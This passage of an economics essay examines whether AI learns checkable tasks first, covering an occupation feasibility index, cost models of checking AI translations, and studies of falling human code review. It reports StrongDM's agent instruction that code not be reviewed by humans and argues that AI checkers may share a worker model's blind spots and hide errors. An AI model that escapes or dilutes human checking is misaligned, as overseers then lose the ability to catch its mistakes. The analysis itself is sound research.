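It first decides whether a task needs a physical body. If so, the task scores zero, and 43.9% of the tasks drop out this way. Every other task gets a mark from 1 to 10 on each of eight properties:

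- how exactly someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting
- whether the AI can observe the information it needs
- how little the task varies from case to case
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how soon and how precisely feedback arrives
- whether software can do the task through commands, without a screen and mouse
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

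If S is the average of the eight marks, the task's score is

100 × (S − 1) / 9

so a task with ten on everything gets 100. The score for an occupation is the average over its tasks, with more weight for the important ones. The rating takes the occupation into account, because a legal secretary's letter is often routine and a chief executive's seldom is.

Data entry clerks score highest, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs average 56 and construction jobs 8. Ratings by two other language models had correlations of about 0.97 across occupations. This shows that the models applied the instructions similarly, but they could all make the same errors about a job.

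Verification is one of eight equally weighted properties in the index, so checkability affects the score less than the index's purpose suggests. A task that nobody could verify, with a 1 for that property and a 10 for the other seven, would score 87.5, which is higher than any occupation's average. By contrast, a task has to meet all three of Karpathy's conditions.

This may explain why mental health counsellors and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though the instructions use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of a result that professionals dispute. The median is also low because so many jobs are mostly physical.

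For comparison, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use an older measure of exposure to AI by Eloundou and colleagues, which scores tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.91. Among tasks that don't require a body, it is only 0.38, and it falls to −0.10 when the older scores come from people instead of a model.

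Physical jobs can create a high correlation between two measures that disagree about desk jobs. Suppose two desk jobs score 40 and 80 on one measure and 80 and 40 on the other, which gives a correlation of −1. Adding two physical jobs that score zero on both raises the correlation to +0.64. The increase comes from both measures scoring physical jobs lower than desk jobs, so it is little evidence that they agree about desk jobs.

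The two measures disagree about some occupations. Editors, writers, physicists and biochemists have high exposure on the older measure but low feasibility for training. A language model already saves them time, but their digital work is hard to verify or simulate. Power plant operators and railroad conductors have low exposure but high feasibility. They do little writing, but instruments quickly show whether a decision worked, and a developer could simulate much of the setting.

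If reinforcement learning drives progress from now on, AI should improve faster at an operator's monitoring tasks than at a physicist's work. The index can't yet confirm this, because it records language models' judgments of which tasks are trainable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave a comparison with actual adoption to future work. Even if a model can do a task, employers may not use it, for reasons such as cost and liability.

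### Skills learned by imitation

Language models wrote fluently and translated well before developers trained them much on exact checks. They learned from an enormous amount of human text. In this kind of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the penalty is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. At p = 1/2 the penalty is 1, and at p = 1/8 it is 3. An update then makes the actual word more likely.

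A translator might turn the French "J'ai froid" into "I'm cold" or "I feel cold". Both are fine, but training on the first penalises a model for predicting the second. Matching the example is therefore a poor test of a single translation. Training on millions of examples still teaches a model to translate, because good translations outnumber bad ones.

Whether this is an exception to the verifier's law depends on what counts as checking. Comparing a predicted word with the actual one is automatic and fast, and takes little compute, so a defender could say that next-word prediction is highly checkable. Karpathy allows for this in the passage Willison quotes, where he says that a verifiable task can be optimised "directly or via reinforcement learning". But almost any activity with a large written record would then be checkable, including philosophy and horoscopes, and the law would no longer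 predict which skills AI acquires first. If checking means telling good translations from bad ones, translation is an exception, because AI got good at it by copying plentiful examples.

Training a model to copy human work doesn't directly push it to do better than the people it learned from. Training on wins, by contrast, led AlphaGo to moves that few professionals would have considered. A weaker form of the law might therefore still hold, in which examples can take a model to roughly human level but it needs a check to go much further.

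Persuasion is a problem even for the weaker form of the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Whether someone donates is easy to observe, but a single donation is weak evidence of the message's effect, because the person might have given anyway. If 10% of people donate after one message and 12% after another, a test with the usual statistical standards needs about 3,800 people per message to detect the difference reliably. A mathematics verifier can judge a single attempt in a fraction of a second. Persuasion falls well short of Wei's requirement of low noise, but the AI systems still did better than experts.

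One possible explanation is that people get the same poor feedback. A canvasser meets a few dozen households in an evening and can't easily tell a good argument from a generous neighbourhood. If human experts are further from the best possible performance in such work, a model could outperform them just by combining what thousands of writers and speakers have tried. Outperforming people would then be easier in persuasion than in chess. GDPval is a milder case, since in September 2025 experts already rated nearly half of one model's products as good as a professional's.

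### Whether practice carries over

The law could also fail if practice on checkable tasks made models better at tasks that are hard to check. For example, proving theorems might teach a model to notice gaps in an argument, a skill it could also use on a legal memo that no program can grade.

In the small-model experiments in *To Mix or To Merge*, reinforcement learning on agent tasks made a model better at judging solutions in all three subjects tested. But training on five subjects together made a model much worse at judging instruction following when it read the reasoning, although it followed instructions very well itself. So a model can improve at one task and get worse at a related one. All of these subjects have automatic checks of some kind, so the experiments are not direct evidence about essays or business plans.

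*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built specifically for robots. If the claim is right, a model's skill can spread well beyond the tasks it was trained on. But robot tasks are also checkable, since anyone can see whether a robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, so this doesn't show skill spreading from checkable to uncheckable work.

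The RLI comes closer, since people judge work that mostly has no answer key, and scores have risen quickly. That rise would be strong evidence of carry-over if the models had been trained only on exactly checkable tasks. But developers also train models with rubrics, model judges and human examples, any of which could have taught a model to design a better ring or advertisement.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could take two copies of one model, train only one on mathematics and code with exact checks, and have experts compare both copies' memos and designs without knowing which copy produced them. Both groups would need long and short answers of similar quality, because a model trained on mathematics may simply write more, and judges often prefer longer answers. The comparison would also have to include work that no judge had scored during training. The experiment would be expensive,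 mainly because of the experts' time.

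## The cost of checking and what gets handed to AI

A company may keep a task with its staff even though AI can do it, or give AI a task that it sometimes gets wrong. The choice depends partly on the cost of checking, but also on the cost of the work and of mistakes.

Suppose a translator charges $100 to translate a page of operating instructions for a machine, and never makes a mistake. AI translates the page for $2 but gets something seriously wrong on 5% of pages. A second translator can check a page for $30, finds every mistake, and corrects it at no extra charge. The average cost of a page is then

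- h if a person translates it
- a + pL if AI translates it and nobody checks
- a + v if AI translates it and somebody checks

where h is the person's price, a is the AI's, p is its error rate, L is the cost of a mistake and v is the cost of a check. The check would cost more, say $120, if the checker had to follow the instructions on a real machine.

| Cost of a mistake | Cost of a check | Person | Unchecked AI | Checked AI | Cheapest |
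|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $30 | $100 | $12 | $32 | Unchecked AI |
| $1,000 | $30 | $100 | $52 | $32 | Checked AI |
| $1,000 | $120 | $100 | $52 | $122 | Unchecked AI |
| $5,000 | $120 | $100 | $252 | $122 | Person |

In this example, the cost of checking affects who does the work only when mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs less than $1,960, the page goes to AI whatever a check costs. Above that, it goes to AI only if a check costs less than $98.

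Better AI also makes checking less worthwhile. At a 5% error rate, a $30 check pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $600. At a 1% error rate, a mistake would have to cost more than $3,000.

### Four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply two such costs to the whole economy. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the cost to automate and the cost to verify are

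c_A(i) = i / K

c_H(i) = w · t(i) / S

where K is the amount of computing power, w is the human wage, t(i) is how long a mistake takes to come to light, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because the checker remains responsible for the result until then.

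Firms automate a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage, and they can afford to check it if the cost of checking, c_H, is below a budget B. These two thresholds divide work into four zones. The examples and numbers below are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with a good test suite | 30 |
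| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A plan for entering a new market | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 20 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Making pupils curious | 20 |

The paper's main warning sign is the *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that firms can automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Here the gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points, yet AI does 30 of the 100 tasks without an affordable check. The gap is smaller than 30 because it subtracts the 20 artisan tasks, which people can afford to check but AI can't cheaply do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this offset. The size of the runaway risk zone, here 30 tasks, is more useful than the gap.

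More computing power lowers the cost to automate but not the cost for a person to verify, so the runaway risk zone tends to grow. Automation may also make checking more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing it. In a simple version of the model, experience settles at

S* = (T + T_sim) / d

where T is the time people spend on the work, T_sim is the time they spend practising on simulated work, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half the translating and nobody practises in other ways, experience eventually halves and the $30 check costs $60. For a mistake that costs $1,000, unchecked AI at $52 would then be cheaper than checked AI at $62. A firm could avoid this by paying junior translators to practise, but a rival could hire them once they were trained.

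Firms may also skip checks that would save more than they cost when everyone's losses are counted. Suppose a mistake costs $5,000, but the translation agency pays only $500 of that and its customer bears the rest. An unchecked page costs the agency $27 on average, while a page with a $30 check costs it $32, so the agency doesn't check. If the customer's losses are included, the unchecked page costs $252 on average. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules and insurance that make firms pay for more of the damage, which would give them a reason to spend more on checking.

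Catalini and colleagues also use the model to argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread early because users could judge the results in seconds. That is plausible, but developers also had enormous amounts of text, images and code to train these products on. The argument about checking would be more convincing if it explained why some products failed to spread even though the AI already did the work well.

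### What happened to code review at one company

At software companies, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague routinely reviews it before it goes into the program. These reviews leave records that researchers can count.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study's data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

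Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer each month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

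Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company mostly closed the gap by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

With 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, these shares imply that about 2.4 times as many received a human review and roughly nine times as many received none. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without a comment. This is good evidence that careful reading did not keep up with the volume of code.

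The company's records showed no sign of damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests of quality, because developers don't reverse or fix faults they haven't noticed, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. In terms of the translation example, mistakes could have been rare, minor or not yet visible.

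At this company, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to roughly $19. Spending per developer rose from $42 to $856 over the same period. In Catalini and colleagues' model, by contrast, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. Developers at the company were giving the tool more to do, and their pull requests were also getting larger.

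Public software projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with traces of AI than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds.

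He et al. found no such gap when comparing AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. So the gap on GitHub may come partly from who uses AI, or on which projects, rather than from reviewers trusting AI's code more. Comments on the other pull requests may have fallen because reviewers had less time, or because some of that code was also written by AI but couldn't be identified as such.

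Developers disagree about whether to resist this trend. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees human review as what keeps companies from getting the full benefit of AI, and the other wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes an extreme version of the first position. Its instructions to AI agents state that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

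### More code, but not as much more software

Merged code must still go through later stages before it becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI through those stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had these tools.

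AI raised the number of *commits* (small recorded changes to code) by up to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by 30%.

The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of agents that work on their own, but the 30% rise in releases doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. The gap is still large for the tools that both figures cover, with commits up by about 140% and releases up by 30%.

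Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. If code X and human effort H have equal weight, the output of a stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but the pattern is the same with other weights.

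The human effort in this formula includes polishing programs and deciding which ones to release, as well as checking them, so the gap between commits and releases doesn't measure the effort of checking alone. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than the code people wrote before.

Users gained less than even the increase in releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Better checking wouldn't help if an app already works but nobody wants it.

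### Whether people hand over the checkable tasks

These studies show that people hand a great deal of programming to AI. Programming is unusually easy to test, but the studies don't compare it with other work, so they can't show that people hand it over for that reason. Programming is also digital, well paid and familiar to the people who build AI tools, which might explain the pattern instead.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 2.1 times as many new features, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. A bug fix is often easier to check than a new feature, because the programmer can see whether the fault is gone. The larger increase in bug fixes therefore fits the idea that people hand checkable work to AI. But AI could also have introduced more bugs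 to fix, and He and colleagues could not tell old bugs from new ones.

A better test would need records of which tasks people delegate completely and which they do together with AI. Researchers could compare these records with ratings of how checkable each task is, such as those in the RL Feasibility Index. They would also need to know how serious mistakes are in each task because, going by the translation example, people will delegate plenty of uncheckable work when the consequences of mistakes are minor.

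Delegation may also not follow checkability when tasks come in sequence. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, models work in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Suppose a job has three steps, and AI does each for $1. It makes no mistakes on the first and last, but its mistakes on the middle step cost $50 on average. A person would do the middle step for $40, but passing the work to that person and back costs $15 each way, because somebody has to read what has happened so far. The job then costs 1 + 15 + 40 + 15 + 1 = $72 with the person involved, and $53 if AI does everything. The company therefore gives AI the middle step too, although a person would be cheaper for that step alone ($40 compared with $51).

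The same handover costs can keep an easily checked step with a person, if the steps around it need one.

### Why checkable work may stay with people

Before AI can do a task for a particular firm, someone may have to train it on the firm's data or write tests for its work. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how such fixed costs affect automation. Suppose it costs $50,000 to prepare an AI system for the machine instructions. With a $30 check, AI saves $68 a page compared with the translator, so the firm needs 736 pages to recover its money. A firm that translates 10,000 pages a year would do so within a month, while one that translates 100 would need more than seven years, even though the work is equally checkable in both.

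Lashkari and colleagues apply their model to computer vision, where the fixed cost is mainly that of training or fine-tuning a model. They project that 23% of US firms, accounting for 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. They attribute about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's comparative advantage to scale. The March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale* gave roughly three quarters, so the exact share isn't settled. The share may also be lower for general language models, which many firms can use without any training of their own. But a firm training a model by reinforcement learning on its own tasks would still have to build a practice environment and a verifier, and would have to weigh that fixed cost in the same way.

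The law can also keep checkable work with people. In many countries, only a licensed professional may prescribe certain medicines or sign an audit report. A program can quickly check a prescription for dangerous drug combinations, but it still can't legally prescribe. Liability has a similar effect even where the law allows automation. Catalini and colleagues expect clients to pay doctors and engineers more for taking responsibility for an answer than for producing it. A firm might pay for a human signature even on work it believes is correct, because the signature determines who pays for any errors.

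Many tasks also need a body, including some that are very easy to check. Anyone can see whether a pipe still leaks.

In other cases, people will be cheaper. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, and sometimes at related tasks. Each task goes to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. For instance, if machines take over billing calls, the recordings could help them handle complaints, and data from complaints could then help them with sales.

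If data can spread in this way from any task to any other through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually do almost everything in the model. But if the amount of capital is fixed, this takes a long time, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to the square root of time, for example, and people did half of the tasks after 4 years, they would do a quarter after 16 years and an eighth after 64. Machines could do many of the remaining tasks, but people would do them at a lower cost.

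Farboodi and colleagues don't include checking in this process, though it seems likely to matter. A million recorded calls are more useful for training if the company knows which ones solved the customer's problem. A system trained on work that nobody checked could also repeat the previous system's mistakes. Automation might therefore spread fastest from tasks whose results are easy to observe. That would connect this model to Wei's law, but nobody has tested the idea.

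### Whether human checking limits what AI can produce

Catalini and colleagues predict that people's capacity to check will become the main limit on economic growth. As AI produces more, the hours available for checking barely change, and in their model only checked work adds to output.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption. In the translation example, 95% of unchecked pages are correct, and leaving them unchecked is the best choice when mistakes do little harm. Under the model, all of those pages would be worthless. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that human checking limits how much *checked* work an economy can produce. The company that He and colleagues studied merged far more code than its reviewers could read carefully, so the shortage of reviewers did not stop production, but it meant that people knew less about the code.

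A company can also check a sample. Suppose it has 10,000 translated pages, checking a page costs $30, and a mistake costs $1,000. Checking every page is worthwhile if more than 3% contain a mistake. Checking 1,000 random pages costs $30,000, or $3 for each page in the batch. If 5% of those pages contain mistakes, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the company can be fairly sure that the true rate is above 3%. The cost of the sample doesn't grow with the number of pages, but mistakes in the other 9,000 pages remain uncorrected.

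The most common reply to the prediction is that AI can do the checking, as it already does for most pull requests at He and colleagues' company. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. If a model mistranslates a technical term, a copy of that model may miss the error when it checks the translation.

The effect could be large. Suppose an AI check costs $1 and a mistake costs $1,000. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, the average cost per page is 2 + 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = $8, compared with $32 for a human check. If it misses six in ten because it misreads the same passages as the translator, the average rises to $33. If each mistake cost $5,000, the average would be $153 with the checker that misses six in ten, and still $32 with a human check.

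The company might not notice the problem. The better checker would flag 4.5% of pages and the worse one only 2%, so the translations would seem to have improved.

Catalini and colleagues assume that AI checkers share many of the worker's errors, but they don't measure how many. The Bun port is a small piece of evidence against this, since copies of Claude found faults in other copies' work that the compiler had missed. The copies' errors therefore didn't overlap completely, but we don't know how many faults they all missed. A researcher could measure the overlap by collecting real mistakes by one model, finding equally serious mistakes by people and by other models, and comparing how often the first model catches each kind.

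A fixed program, such as a compiler or a proof kernel, is less likely to share a language model's misunderstandings, though it can still enforce the wrong requirement. Human checkers also make mistakes, so it is fair to compare an AI reviewer with the reviews that busy people actually give. At He and colleagues' company, a growing share of those reviews were approvals without a comment.

People's checking may also help to replace them. When an expert corrects an AI's work, the correction can become training data, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the *codifier's curse*. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, predict instead that people will always be needed to evaluate and audit AI, because standards and circumstances keep changing. In their model, the long-run share of labour that goes to such work is

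s = γδ / [γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)]

where γ measures how much AI capability raises output, δ is the rate at which that capability goes out of date, α is capital's share of output and r is the discount rate. If γ is 0.05, δ is 0.2, α is one third and r is 0.05, the share is about 5.7%. Ansari and colleagues' own rough estimate is 5% to 7%.

The share is above zero whenever capability goes out of date, but this depends on the model's assumption that only people can keep it current. If AI could reliably write its own new tests and rubrics as standards changed, the formula would no longer guarantee people any of this work.
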